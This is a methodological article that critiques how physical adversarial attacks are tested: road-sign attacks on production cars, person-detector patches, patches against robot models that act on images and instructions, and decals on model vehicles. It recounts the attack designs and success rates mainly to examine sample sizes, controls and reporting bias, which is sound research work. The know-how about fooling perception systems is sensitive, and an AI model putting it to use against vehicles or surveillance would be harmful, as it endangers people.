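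The claim of reliability is weaker. In the abstract, Wang and colleagues describe attack success against certain functions of commercial systems as highly reliable, at 100%, but an attack that works 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding in all three trials. Excluding a true rate of 90% or less with the exact interval would take 36 successes in a row, or about 24 hours of testing at the team's pace.

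Pooling the two successful combinations gives six successes in six runs, which raises the lower limit only to 54.1%. Even this is too high, since the two were picked out of 30 because they had succeeded. No combination in the experiment gave mixed results, which makes a high success rate more plausible than it would be from these limits alone, but only for those printed signs, on those cars, on that roof at 5 mph.

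UC Irvine (2025) left out most of these conditions in its press release. It announced that cheap attacks can make signs undetectable to the software in some autonomous vehicles and make nonexistent signs appear to others. It called the study the first large-scale evaluation of sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The word "some" is accurate, but the tests used ordinary production cars and focused on hiding signs. The university also warned of speeding and unintended emergency braking, although the team judged success only by what the car displayed.

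### When half the frames mean no successes

Wang and colleagues suggest a partial explanation for the gap between academic detectors and cars. They found that most of the cars store a detected sign's type and location until the car has finished reacting to the sign, which they call spatial memorization. When the team showed a car a stop sign for one second, hid it and waited 60 seconds, the car still had the sign in memory.

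Memory makes hiding a sign much harder, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. Suppose the detector recognizes an altered sign in every frame of the first half of the approach and in none of the second half. Counting frames would give the attack a 50% success rate. But the car stores the sign during the first half and still has it in memory when it arrives, so the attack fails.

The same memory helps an attacker who uses a fake sign. If the detector misses the fake throughout the first half of the frames and recognises it throughout the second, the per-frame success rate is again 50%. But the attack has succeeded completely, because the car stores a fake sign as soon as it detects one.

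More generally, suppose there are m separate moments during the approach at which the car could register a sign, and the attack succeeds at each with independent probability f. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = fᵐ

chance of faking a sign = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

With ten such moments, stickers that hide a sign 90% of the time at each moment keep it hidden throughout 34.9% of drives. The car registers a fake sign in 65.1% of drives even if the detector recognises it only 10% of the time at each moment.

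Frames from a real drive aren't independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, an attack succeeds in every frame of a drive or in none, so a 50% frame success rate means that the attack succeeds in half the drives, whether it hides a sign or fakes one. If the car stores a sign after detecting it in a single frame, a 50% frame success rate is therefore compatible with success in anywhere from 0% to 50% of drives for hiding, and from 50% to 100% for faking.

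The original papers contain examples of how this could change a result. Jia and colleagues filmed their signs from a car moving at 20 to 30 km/h. The hiding attack succeeded in 795 of 824 frames (96.48%) and the fake sign in 381 of 630 (60.48%). Hiding looks much easier by this measure, but a car with memory could have stored the real sign if the detector saw it in even a few of the other 29 frames. The 381 detections of the fake sign would be more than enough for such a car to store it.

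Zhao and colleagues found that their hiding attack worked better from far away than from nearby. On a straight approach between 5 and 25 metres, the detector missed the sign in 60% of frames on average. The remaining 40% would give a car many chances to detect the sign, mostly as it got closer, so the attack is badly suited to a system that has to detect the sign only once.

Wang and colleagues built a new success measure on this idea. It divides the approach into segments, each as long as the distance the car travels while storing a sign, and a hiding attack must succeed in every segment. When they applied it to earlier attacks on detectors whose inner workings the attacker knows, the average success rate dropped from about 56% to about 7%. In some cases, a design improvement raised the success rate by over 20 percentage points under the old measure but by about one point under the new measure.

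These recalculated rates come from academic detectors combined with a model of memory, so they show how memory could affect an attack but not how much of the rooftop results it explains. One of the four cars complicates the explanation because every attack on it failed even though it showed no sign of memory. Four cars are too few to tell how much of the difference between them comes from memory, better detectors or the rebuilt attacks.

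The team's success rule may partly explain the puzzling results. The team counts an attack as failed if the car displays the correct sign at any point during a run, whether or not the car remembers the sign afterwards. An attack must therefore hide the sign almost continuously, even from a car without memory. A fair comparison with the original papers would have to apply the same rule to their videos.

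The low speed probably also made it harder to hide a sign. A car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres at 5 mph and just over two seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs a fixed time to register a sign, the slower one gets about six times as many chances. Some of the 28 failed attacks might therefore do better at normal road speeds. For the same reason, the two successful attacks passed a demanding test, though each passed it only three times.

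### Ten runs with a fake sign

The 2025 team that had trouble rebuilding the earlier attack also tested its own attack, DiffSign, on two production cars from leading brands. DiffSign, presented in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, uses an image generator to make posters that detectors mistake for road signs but people seldom do. The researchers drove each car past the posters on a sunny afternoon and watched whether a 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" sign appeared on its display. They made ten runs per scenario. After each run, they drove the car away from the site to clear its memory, as Wang and colleagues had recommended, because one detection could otherwise have produced ten successes.

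The researchers report an overall success rate of 97%, without counts or an interval. Ten runs can only give multiples of 10%, so the 97% must combine several scenarios. The smallest total that fits is 29 successes in 30 runs, which would have an exact interval of 82.8% to 99.9% if the runs were independent. In their conclusion, they write that DiffSign reaches "up to 97%" on these cars. That would make 97% a maximum, but no single ten-run scenario could have produced it.

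DiffSign's 97% success rate on two cars doesn't contradict the 6.67% rate on four, because DiffSign fakes a sign, while the hiding attacks have to defeat the car at every moment of the approach. At night, its fake stop sign fooled an academic detector in only 47.8% of frames, but DiffSign relies on this difference to argue that a car's memory could turn that into 100% success. The prediction is reasonable but untested, because the tests on cars used other signs in daylight.

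Ten runs are a clear improvement on three, but the researchers acknowledge that testing only two cars and two sign types limits how far their findings generalise. They also kept the brands anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether either model was among the four that Wang and colleagues tested.

The researchers report no tests of a control poster on either car. In software, they generated images without the part of the method that targets the detector, and the detector took these for a stop sign in 0.9% of cases and for a speed limit sign in 0.3%. A few runs past a poster of such an image would have shown whether the cars were responding to the computed pattern or would accept any roughly sign-like poster beside the road.

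## Cardboard cut-outs, averaged scores and a result left out

People are difficult test subjects because they never stand the same way twice and a patch hangs differently on each body. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues replaced the people with six life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and the printed patch with a digital screen. They filmed the cut-outs at distances of 2 to 9 metres and at angles of up to 45° to either side and up to 20° above and below.

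The patches came from a new method that groups pixels into small blocks of one colour, so that less of the pattern blurs away at a distance. The team computed two patches this way against the detector YOLOv2 and compared them with the 2019 hand-held patch by Thys and colleagues. The team criticises the isolated successes in earlier studies, and its protocol is a serious attempt to improve on them. But it also left out a set of physical results, which it mentions in a single sentence.

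### What a cut-out holds still

A screen shows every patch in the same place, at the same size and angle, on a body that never moves. The clothes and the laboratory's lighting also stay the same. With printed patches on people, a difference between two patches could come from a bad print, a crease or a change of posture.

The team also showed a black screen and a screen of random noise. Both cover as much of the cut-out as the patch does, so they work as size-matched controls. The detector's confidence scores for the cut-outs fell with distance even without a patch, so a low score at 9 metres means little without the black-screen score for comparison.

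A cut-out is a flat photograph, so from 45° it looks narrower but still shows the person's front, whereas a real person would show a shoulder and part of their side. The screen displaying the pattern is flat and rigid, emits its own light, and can show colours that a printer can't. The team also dropped the part of the computation that favours printable colours. The protocol is good for finding out which of two patterns is stronger on a screen in front of a photograph, but it can't show how often a person in a patterned shirt would go undetected.

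Bagley and colleagues also tested two of the patches on real people, who turned, moved around and stretched out their limbs. According to a caption, the patches failed to fool the detector in most of these cases. Few attack papers report such failures. But Bagley and colleagues don't say how many people took part, and their conclusion still claims "strong real-world robustness", which is hard to reconcile with the caption.

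### A score averaged over frames

The team took the highest detection score in each frame, which expresses the detector's confidence, and averaged these scores over the frames. This measure has an advantage over counting successes because it also shows when a patch weakens a detection without removing it.

Nobody can convert an average score into a success rate without knowing how the scores vary. Suppose a detector reports a person whenever the score is above 0.4. A patch that keeps the score at 0.5 in every frame never hides anyone. A patch that produces 0.1 in half the frames and 0.9 in the rest has the same average but hides the person half the time. If the threshold were 0.6, the first patch would always hide the person and the second would still do so half the time.

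The paper says the team extracted "a number of frames" but not how many. It gives no intervals and describes no repeated sessions. The missing frame count probably matters least, because frames of a motionless cut-out behind a motionless screen are nearly identical. Repeating the measurements after taking the equipment down and setting it up again would have been far more informative.

The patches generally weakened with distance, but some of the curves have large spikes that break this trend. The team suggests causes such as ambient lighting, although the laboratory was supposed to control that. A spike might be noise, or the patch might work differently at a certain size in the image. A second session would help to distinguish the two, since a real effect should return at the same distance.

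### What "tend to outperform" can mean

The team concludes that its two patches "tend to outperform" the older one at most distances. With six cut-outs, even a fairly consistent advantage can arise by luck. If a new patch and the old one were equally good, the new one would still win on at least five of the six about 11% of the time. It would win on all six only once in 64 experiments on average, so that result would be reasonable evidence that the new patch is better.

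The graphs are harder to judge by eye because they compare two new patches with only one old one. If all three were equally good, one of the new patches would have the lowest score on any given cut-out two times out of three, and on at least five of the six cut-outs in 35% of experiments. Measuring at more distances doesn't fix this, because those measurements reuse the same cut-outs and patches.

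The digital results suggest that luck in computing a patch also matters. The scores are average precision, where lower means a stronger attack. The older patch scored 25.0, and the two new ones scored 22.2 and 16.3. The new patches differ only in their number of colour blocks, 4,000 against 3,600, and the team found that this number stops mattering above about 1,000. Yet their scores are 5.9 points apart, while the weaker one beats the older patch by only 2.8. To show that the new method is better, the team would have to compute several patches with each method and compare the two sets of scores.

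### The missing black-box results

An attack is called black-box when the attacker doesn't know the inner workings of the target. The team tested black-box attacks digitally by trying its YOLOv2 patches on seven other detectors. Some were vulnerable, while others were only slightly vulnerable or not at all. Against the largest version of YOLOv5, both new patches lowered average precision to about 78, compared with 88 for random noise alone.

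The team also ran black-box tests with physical patches, but writes that the results "were not good enough to be reported". It doesn't name the detectors or give any scores, so the patches might have had no effect, or they might have worked half as well as they did against YOLOv2.

These results are directly relevant to the paper's own threat model, in which a patch is supposed to work against unknown detectors. Somebody trying to evade a camera will seldom know which detector it uses. The team already had the numbers, so they would have been easy to include.

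Bagley and colleagues deserve some credit for disclosing the omission, because most omitted results go unmentioned. But a reviewer who later collects physical black-box results will have no number to enter for this paper. If other teams make the same choice, the reviewer's average will include only the results that teams considered good enough to report.

### Ten teams with five trials each

Suppose ten teams test an attack that works 20% of the time. Each team runs five trials and publishes only if at least three succeed. On average, about 3.3 teams will see no successes, 4.1 will see one, 2.0 will see two, and 0.6 will see three or more.

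A team has a 5.12% chance of exactly three successes, a 0.64% chance of four and a 0.03% chance of five, which adds up to 5.79%. The average number of successes in a published paper is therefore

(3 × 5.12 + 4 × 0.64 + 5 × 0.03) / 5.79 ≈ 3.12

Out of five trials, that is 62.4%, more than three times the true rate. This could happen even if every published paper reported its own five trials accurately.

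The published average also says very little about the true rate, because the rule for publishing already forces it to be at least 60%:

| True success rate | Share of teams that publish | Average published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 60.5% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 62.4% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| 80% | 94.2% | 82.6% |

Intervals in the individual papers help a little. For three successes in five trials, the exact interval runs from 14.7% to 94.7%, which still includes the true rate of 20%. Combining papers makes the problem worse. Ten published papers might report a total of 31 successes in 50 trials, with an interval from about 47% to 75%. That looks like solid evidence, but the whole interval is well above the true rate.

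Larger studies would mostly prevent this. If each team ran 50 trials and still required a 60% success rate, an attack that works 20% of the time would get published less than once in 100 million attempts. The example is extreme, since real teams don't all apply the same strict rule. Still, small trials and a preference for successes are both common in this field, and each makes the other more harmful.

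### Eight papers from 2025 and 2026

This section examines eight papers to see whether recent work presents isolated successes. They came from searches of 2025 and 2026 preprints about attacks on person detectors, road-sign recognition, driving models and robots, and all eight describe a test with a real object. They were chosen to cover a range of targets, not at random, so the counts apply only to these eight papers.

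Four of the papers attack robot arms whose control model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) put a printed patch in the camera's view. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a patterned ball six centimetres across. *AttackVLA* (2025) compares three attacks, two of which tamper with the model's training.

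Among the others, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had volunteers wear a patch. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) tested a patch on bottles. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a defence paper, put printed bars on a speed limit sign. The eighth is *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, the source of the DiffSign posters.

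| Paper | Physical trials | Independent unit | Interval | Control with the real object | Attack's failures | Footage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Han and colleagues | 50 with and 50 without the patch, for each of two tasks | Robot run | No | No patch | In the rates | Stills |
| Yang and colleagues | Number not stated; five tasks, two models | Robot run | No | No ball | In the rates | Stills |
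| *Hidden in Plain Sight* | One sequence, patch inserted twice | The sequence | No | Patch removed | None | Stills |
| *AttackVLA* | 200 | Robot run | No | Clean runs for one attack | In the rates | Videos |
| Yan and colleagues | 20 in each of nine positions | Wearer (number not stated) | No | No patch | In the rates | Stills |
| *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack* | Ten per scenario, on two cars | Car | No | None reported | In the rates | Stills |
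| *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches* | Four | Bottle (three) | No | No patch | Every outcome listed | Stills |
| *Distilling Vision-Language Models* | Four photographs, four models | Photograph | No | None reported | Counted | Stills |

The complaint about isolated successes fits only one of the eight well. In the robot test of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the arm moves to the attacker's chosen position when the patch appears, resumes its task when the patch disappears, and is diverted again when the patch returns. Switching the patch on and off in one scene is much more convincing than an ordinary clip because it makes coincidence unlikely, but it still shows only one sequence.

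The other papers give rates, or at least list several outcomes. None of the eight reports an interval or a real-object test with a plain patch, ball or sticker of the same size. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* judges that evaluation protocols "remain uneven", and both omissions support that judgement.

The strongest test is by Wang, Han and colleagues. In one of their two tasks, the robot succeeded in 36 of 50 runs without the patch and 6 of 50 with it. The exact 95% confidence intervals, 57.5% to 83.8% and 4.5% to 24.3%, are far apart. The 88% failure rate with the patch overstates the attack's success rate, because the robot also failed in 28% of runs without the patch. If the patch never turned a failure into a success, it spoiled about 83% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

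A plain board of the same size could account for part of the 60-point fall. In the simulated tests of *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the robot failed in 23.5% of runs without a patch and 39.5% with a harmless patch. That 16-point difference is too small to explain the whole fall, but it is large enough to matter for a weaker attack.

Yang and colleagues give success rates to the nearest percent but don't say how many runs the robot made. Their results include both 35% and 36%. If every result came from the same number of runs, that number must be more than 50, and the total must be at least 1,020. One would expect the paper to mention that many runs.

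The same paper divides each drop in the real robot's success by the drop in simulation, and all ten ratios fall between 79% and 84%. With 51 independent runs per result, chance alone would typically move a ratio by roughly 20 points or more. Even with 1,000 runs per result, the ratios would vary more than the paper reports. Without the counts, readers can't work out why the ratios are so similar.

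A stated total can also be unclear. *AttackVLA* says that all its real-robot evaluations used 200 trials, which could mean 200 for each attack or 200 shared among them. One attack succeeded 42.5% of the time, which could be 85 of 200 trials, with an interval of about 36% to 50%, or 17 of 40, with an interval of about 27% to 59%. The paper does report success rates of 50% and below, and says that they are lower than in simulation.

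Yan and colleagues ran 180 trials, all at distances of 1.5 metres or less, and they describe 1.5 metres as far range for surveillance. The tests with the cut-outs all used longer distances. Yan and colleagues also write that the detector "completely fails" when volunteers wear the patch, yet they describe the results from the side as merely acceptable.

With the bottle patch, the detector labelled the original bottle first as a chair and then as a television. It labelled two new bottles correctly but drew their bounding boxes in the wrong place. The attack succeeded in two of four tests if success requires a wrong label, and in all four if any error counts. The paper calls this a pilot and lists every outcome, so readers can apply either criterion.

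The defence paper counts 16 cases, but these are four photographs of one altered sign, each read by four models. The new defence raised correct readings from 6 to 12. Glare in one photograph would affect four of the 16 cases.

Some results labelled "physical" come from simulation. The main results of *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) have columns headed "Physical", but the robot is simulated. The heading refers to the real-world recordings used to train the model on which the team computed its patch. *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a 100% success rate for "physical" patches on a simulated benchmark.

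### Not one frame in 22 videos

Some papers do report failed attacks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) fixed a patch four feet square to the roof of a Jeep and laid others on the ground in the California desert. A drone filmed the Jeep, mostly from 400 feet up. The team expected the detector to report many false objects inside each patch and to miss real objects nearby, but found no frame in the 22 videos in which the patches worked.

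The team then checked for its own mistakes. Close-up phone pictures of the patches did produce false detections, so the printing hadn't ruined them. A picture of a blank white wall produced none, so the detector wasn't just detecting objects everywhere. A patch digitally pasted into a desert picture also worked, which ruled out the scenery as the cause.

That left scale as the most likely explanation. One of the patches covered an area 48 metres wide in the satellite pictures used to compute it, about 40 times the width of the printed version. In a software test, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed the effect.

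This is still a limited test. Hartnett and colleagues tried one attack method and, for all but one patch, skipped the step that prepares a patch for changes in size and angle, which the method's designers had included to help patches work in the physical world. The videos also include footage without patches, and the paper doesn't say how much. Even if all 22 videos had contained a patch and each counted as one independent trial, the true success rate could be as high as 12.7%, with one-sided 95% confidence. With fewer trials, that upper limit would be higher.

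The team admits that it is "difficult to prove a negative" and doesn't claim that every such attack would fail. Yet it concludes that adversarial attacks don't seem to be an immediate threat to safety-critical AI systems. Tests of a few patches on and around one Jeep can't support that conclusion, just as one successful video can't show that an attack is reliable.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reported another failure. It tested the same attack method on five everyday objects, using an industrial printer, and the detector's average confidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.93. An older method lowered a different detector's confidence from 0.96 to 0.88, mostly because of a single cup.

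Both papers report the failure of a method that other researchers developed. Hartnett and colleagues wanted to know whether the threat was real, so either answer would have been worth publishing. The 2025 paper uses the weak results as a comparison for a new approach. This makes failures easier to publish but also a little suspect, since a team has less reason to optimize a rival's method, and the 2025 team used the software's default settings.

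Publishing the failure of one's own attack is harder, but Shrestha and colleagues did so for their decals and added an upper bound. Bagley and colleagues were well placed to do the same. Their equipment had already worked against YOLOv2, so a bad print or a faulty camera would have been an unlikely explanation for a failure against other detectors. Their omitted results would therefore have been easier to interpret than the desert videos.

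## Printed decals on model vehicles, with no success in 21 trials

Shrestha and colleagues put their printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them from above. The attack failed in all 21 pairs of photographs that they counted, and they reported that its true success rate could be as high as 13.3%. The paper gives enough detail to check this bound, which assumes that the 21 pairs are independent. It doesn't say which model produced the simulated rate that the bound is compared with.

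### Decals in a simulated city

For the main experiment, the team rendered ten vehicles in a simulated city, computed decals using seven of them, and tested the decals on the other three, a box truck and two pickups. The test set has 2,534 views from 19 to 63 metres up, at angles from straight down to 70° off vertical.

The team computed the decals against RetinaNet, a detector, and SegFormer-B0, a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of an image instead of drawing boxes. It used nine other models only for testing. A view was eligible for a model only if that model found the vehicle when it had no decal. One model, which searches for whatever a text prompt describes, found no vehicle in any clean view when prompted with "a vehicle seen from above", so the team reported the success rate against it as undefined rather than zero.

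The experiment mainly compared two ways of choosing a decal's colours. The team printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, then computed one decal using the colours that the printer could reproduce and another using evenly spaced digital colours. In the first run, the decal in printable colours did better against all six standard segmentation models. After two more runs of each kind from different random starting points, it was clearly better against only three of the six. The team notes that an exact test comparing three runs with three others can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, the same limit that applied to three drives past an altered sign.

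### What an ordinary decal does

Any decal hides part of a vehicle, so a model may miss the vehicle for reasons unrelated to the computed pattern. To measure this effect, the team repeated the simulated tests with a size-matched control, an ordinary cargo marking of the same size in the same place. They then subtracted the model's failure rate with the control from its failure rate with the adversarial decal to get the net success rate.

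| Model | Fails with adversarial decal | Fails with ordinary decal | Net success |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS (detector) | 5.3% | 4.9% | 0.4 points |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.1% | 3.4% | 1.7 points |
| SegFormer-B0 (segmentation) | 12.7% | 0.1% | 12.7 points |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" (segmentation) | 43.3% | 32.6% | 10.6 points |
| DeepLabv3-R101 (segmentation) | 76.8% | 17.3% | 59.6 points |

(These are the results of the first run with printable colours. The team calculated net success from unrounded rates.)

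An ordinary decal accounts for more than nine tenths of FCOS's 5.3% and three quarters of CLIPSeg's 43.3%, so those figures alone would make the attack look stronger than it is. The largest net figure, for DeepLabv3-R101, describes only about a quarter of the test set, because the model found the vehicle in just 678 of the 2,534 clean views.

Net success can depend heavily on the choice of control. A plain grey square of the same size made SegFormer-B0 fail in 8.2% of eligible views, compared with 0.1% for the cargo marking. Subtracting the grey square's rate instead would reduce net success from 12.7 percentage points to 4.5. The comparison with the cargo marking measures how much an attacker gains over an innocent-looking decal, while the comparison with the grey square measures how much the pattern adds to plain covering. A paper that reports only "net success" should therefore describe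 the control.

Subtracting the control's failure rate also underestimates the adversarial pattern's effect when the control itself causes many failures, as Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) point out in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*. Suppose a grey patch makes a detector miss 40 people out of 100, and an adversarial patch makes it miss the same 40 and 30 others. The raw success rate is 70% and the net rate is 30%. But the detector found only 60 people with the grey patch, and the adversarial patch hid half of them. Liang and colleagues report this 50% figure, which they call the conditional success rate.

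They tested only in software, where either patch can be added to the same picture. In a physical version of the comparison, the camera and object must stay still while someone swaps the patches. The cut-out tests in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* used a screen to do this.

Shrestha and colleagues describe their photographs as pairs, one clean and one with the adversarial decal, and mention no control decal. This omission matters little for the 21 failures, because there were no misses that could have come from the decal simply covering part of the vehicle. It would have mattered a great deal if the attack had often succeeded.

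### Three vehicles, however many views

The 2,534 simulated views include 1,199 of the same box truck. Treating the views as independent would give very narrow confidence intervals, so the team used a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole vehicles. It draws three vehicles at random from the three in the test set, with repeats allowed, and computes the success rate from all their views. It repeats this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

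The vehicle is the right unit to resample for a claim about other vehicles, but three vehicles are very few. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three vehicles in order with replacement, and one of them picks the vehicle with the lowest success rate all three times. That draw comes up 3.7% of the time, more than the 2.5% cut off at the bottom of the interval. The same is true of the vehicle with the highest rate at the top, so the interval always runs from the lowest vehicle's rate to the highest.

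If the rates were 2%, 10% and 30%, with equal numbers of views, the average would be 14% and the interval would run from 2% to 30%. Treating the 2,534 views as independent would give 14% plus or minus 1.4 points.

The team correctly explains that such an interval can exclude zero only when the effect appears on all three vehicles, so a failure to exclude zero is weak evidence that there is no effect. But the team also calls the intervals conservative, which usually means that they contain the true value at least as often as the stated 95%, and these contain it less often. Each randomly chosen vehicle is equally likely to be above or below the median vehicle, so all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time. The interval then misses the median, which makes its real coverage 75%.

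Statisticians know this problem well. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, warns that people turn to the bootstrap for small samples, where its simplest intervals are too narrow. According to *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018), researchers often consider 30 to 50 clusters necessary for reliable intervals. For some methods, 40 may be too few. In simulations for *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026), a related bootstrap with 40 clusters had coverage 1.5 to 4.5 percentage points below its 95% target for ten simultaneous comparisons.

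Results differed among the three vehicles. SegFormer-B0 outlined the box truck better with a decal than without one, apparently because it tended to overlook the truck's plain roof and any marking there helped. An average over all the views therefore partly reflects how many of them show that truck. The team could add vehicles without any physical work, but it would need more vehicle models and would have to render the views again.

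### Twenty-four pairs of photographs

For the physical test, the team printed the decal at reduced size, fixed it to the two die-cast vehicles and photographed them from almost directly above. They converted each camera distance into an equivalent altitude for a full-size vehicle. A 1:24 model photographed from 1.25 metres, for example, looks the same size as the real vehicle from 30 metres.

The experiment used 24 pairs of photographs taken under three kinds of lighting. Each pair showed the vehicle with and without the decal, photographed from the same camera position seconds apart, so the light and exposure hardly changed. RetinaNet found the vehicle in 23 of the 24 clean photographs. Of those 23 pairs, 21 had an equivalent altitude within the simulated range, and RetinaNet also found the vehicle with the decal in all 21.

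With no successes in 21 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

The team compares the absence of any success in 21 trials with a simulated success rate of 12.1%. If the decal worked at that rate, the probability of 21 independent trials all failing would be 0.879^21, or 6.7%. That is slightly above 5%, so the result does not rule out the simulated rate at the 95% confidence level.

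Three more failures would have changed the conclusion by excluding a success rate of 12.1%. With no successes in 24 eligible pairs, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/24), or 11.7%. Two more failures would not have been enough, since the limit for 23 pairs is 12.2%. The two-sided convention would require 29 pairs.

The team estimates that a proper test would need around 100 eligible pairs. Planning for 24 would be risky, because a single success would raise the upper limit on the success rate to 18.3%. With 100 pairs, the team could also measure a rate near 12% instead of only ruling it out. Twelve successes would give an exact 95% interval of 6.4% to 20.0%.

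Reporting only "0%" or "the attack failed" would have hidden how close the result was to supporting the opposite conclusion. The counts also let other researchers combine this result with their own, which they couldn't do with a percentage alone. If another team repeated the test with the same decal and saw no success in 30 independent trials, the combined result would be 0 of 51, with an upper limit of 5.7%.

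SegFormer-B0 identified the model vehicles well enough to qualify in only 5 of the 24 clean photographs, so the paper gives no physical success rate for it. If the team had counted every photograph in which the model missed a vehicle with a decal on it, the 19 ineligible pairs could have looked like a success rate of 79%.

### A simulated rate without a named model

The 12.1% is harder to interpret than the bound. The team describes it as the simulated rate for views from nearly overhead but doesn't name the model, and it doesn't match the results for either obvious candidate, RetinaNet or SegFormer-B0. RetinaNet, which scored the photographs, failed in 5.1% of all eligible simulated views, and none of the four detectors exceeded 11% at any angle in the team's graph. SegFormer-B0 failed in 28.9% of views within 10° of vertical. The paper mentions earlier revisions that used different subsets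 of the views, so the figure may come from one of those, but this is only a guess.

Whether the 21 failures contradict the simulation depends on which model's simulated success rate is used for comparison. At RetinaNet's 5.1%, about one success would be expected in 21 trials, and a third of such sessions would have none. Excluding that rate would take 58 consecutive failures. SegFormer-B0's 28.9% is far above the upper bound of 13.3%, but the photographs provided no usable test of that model.

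So the physical test used a detector that the decal had barely fooled in simulation. The decal's failure to fool the same detector in photographs is roughly what one would expect from the simulation, and it gives very little evidence about whether printing and photographing weakened the decal.

The photographs may also have been harder for the attack than the simulated views. A detection counts if its confidence is at least 0.50. In the three simulated successes that the paper illustrates, the clean confidence was between 0.57 and 0.90, and the decal lowered it to just below the threshold. RetinaNet's confidence was at least 0.95 in 20 of the 24 clean photographs, so the decal would have had to lower it by more than 0.45. Reporting the clean scores is useful because 0.51 and 0.99 both count as detections.

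### Seven poses or 21 pairs

The 24 pairs appear to come from eight camera poses (two vehicles at four distances each), photographed under three kinds of lighting. Seven of the poses are within the simulated altitude range. Shrestha and colleagues treat these seven poses as the independent units when they analyse how far the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence, but they use all 21 pairs from those poses to calculate the bound.

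The two choices are hard to reconcile. If three photographs from one pose are too similar to count separately in the first calculation, they are too similar in the second. With seven trials, the bound becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.348

so the decal could still work about a third of the time from a new pose. The real uncertainty probably lies between the two bounds, because new lighting does change the picture. The team's simulation suggests that it changes the outcome less than distance does. SegFormer-B0's failure rate ranged from 10.8% to 17.4% across three times of day. In views from nearly overhead, it fell from 69.1% at 19 to 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres. If RetinaNet behaves similarly, seven is closer to the right number than 21, although its simulated results show no clear pattern.

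All 21 trials failed, so the outcomes contain no variation to divide between poses and lighting and can't settle the question. Using the smaller number is safer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, takes this approach to a similar problem. The researchers had 670 outputs from 52 prompts but had not kept the individual judgments, so they calculated the interval as if there were only 52 observations.

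The confidence scores show why poses matter. On average, the decal lowered RetinaNet's confidence by 0.024, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067. The interval excludes zero, so the team could have reported a small but statistically significant effect. Instead, it checked each pose separately and found that one pose, with an average drop of 0.150, accounted for almost all of the effect. Without that pose, the average drop was 0.003. The team reported the result as an anomaly.

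The interval was probably too narrow. According to Hesterberg, a simple nominal 95% bootstrap interval misses the true value about 15% of the time with five independent observations and 10% with ten, even when the data are normally distributed.

### The only success was in an excluded pair

The team left three pairs out of the bound. All three show the first vehicle from the closest distance, where the equivalent altitude was below the simulated minimum of 19 metres. In one, RetinaNet missed the vehicle even without the decal. In another, the decal failed. In the third, the decal lowered the detector's confidence from 0.570 to 0.356, the session's only success.

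Shrestha and colleagues say they excluded the pair because of its altitude, not its outcome. This is sensible, because the bound is meant for comparison with the simulation, which has no views from that low. The range also came from the simulation rather than the photographs, so adjusting it to remove one awkward result would have been hard.

The timing of the exclusions is less reassuring. Someone had incorrectly reassembled the printed frame used to measure the camera's position, so the team had to work out the altitudes after the session from the known lengths of the vehicles. It therefore chose the exclusions after taking the photographs, and it is unclear from the paper whether the team had already scored the photographs by then. The exclusions also removed the lowest altitudes, where the simulated attack on SegFormer-B0 was strongest.

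Because the paper gives the outcome of every excluded pair, readers can recalculate the limit for themselves:

| What is counted | Result | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs within the altitude range | 0 of 21 | 13.3% |
| All eligible pairs | 1 of 23 | 19.0% |
| Poses within the altitude range | 0 of 7 | 34.8% |
| All poses, if one success is enough | 1 of 8 | 47.1% |
| Vehicles within the altitude range | 0 of 2 | 77.6% |

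Including the one excluded success raises the limit by less than six points, while counting poses instead of pairs raises it by more than 21 points. The choice of unit therefore affects the limit more than the exclusion does, although the exclusion is more likely to make readers suspicious.

The success is hard to attribute to the pattern. RetinaNet's confidence in the clean vehicle was already low, and a drop of the same size from 0.95 would have left the detection intact. There was also no control photograph to show whether an ordinary decal would have had the same effect.

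A team can avoid most doubts about exclusions by writing down the rule before scoring any photographs. It should then report how many trials the rule removed, what happened in each, and the result with and without them. The paper does most of this, but readers have to calculate the combined limit themselves.

### From die-cast models to full-size cars

Scaling preserves the size of a vehicle in the picture and the detail the camera can resolve. It doesn't reproduce how full-size paint and vinyl reflect sunlight, the haze between a drone and the ground, or the drone's movement. The team took its photographs indoors and on a driveway, and put the decal on a pickup's cargo bed, although it had computed the pattern for the roof. It warns against citing the 13.3% as a bound for full-size vehicles outdoors.

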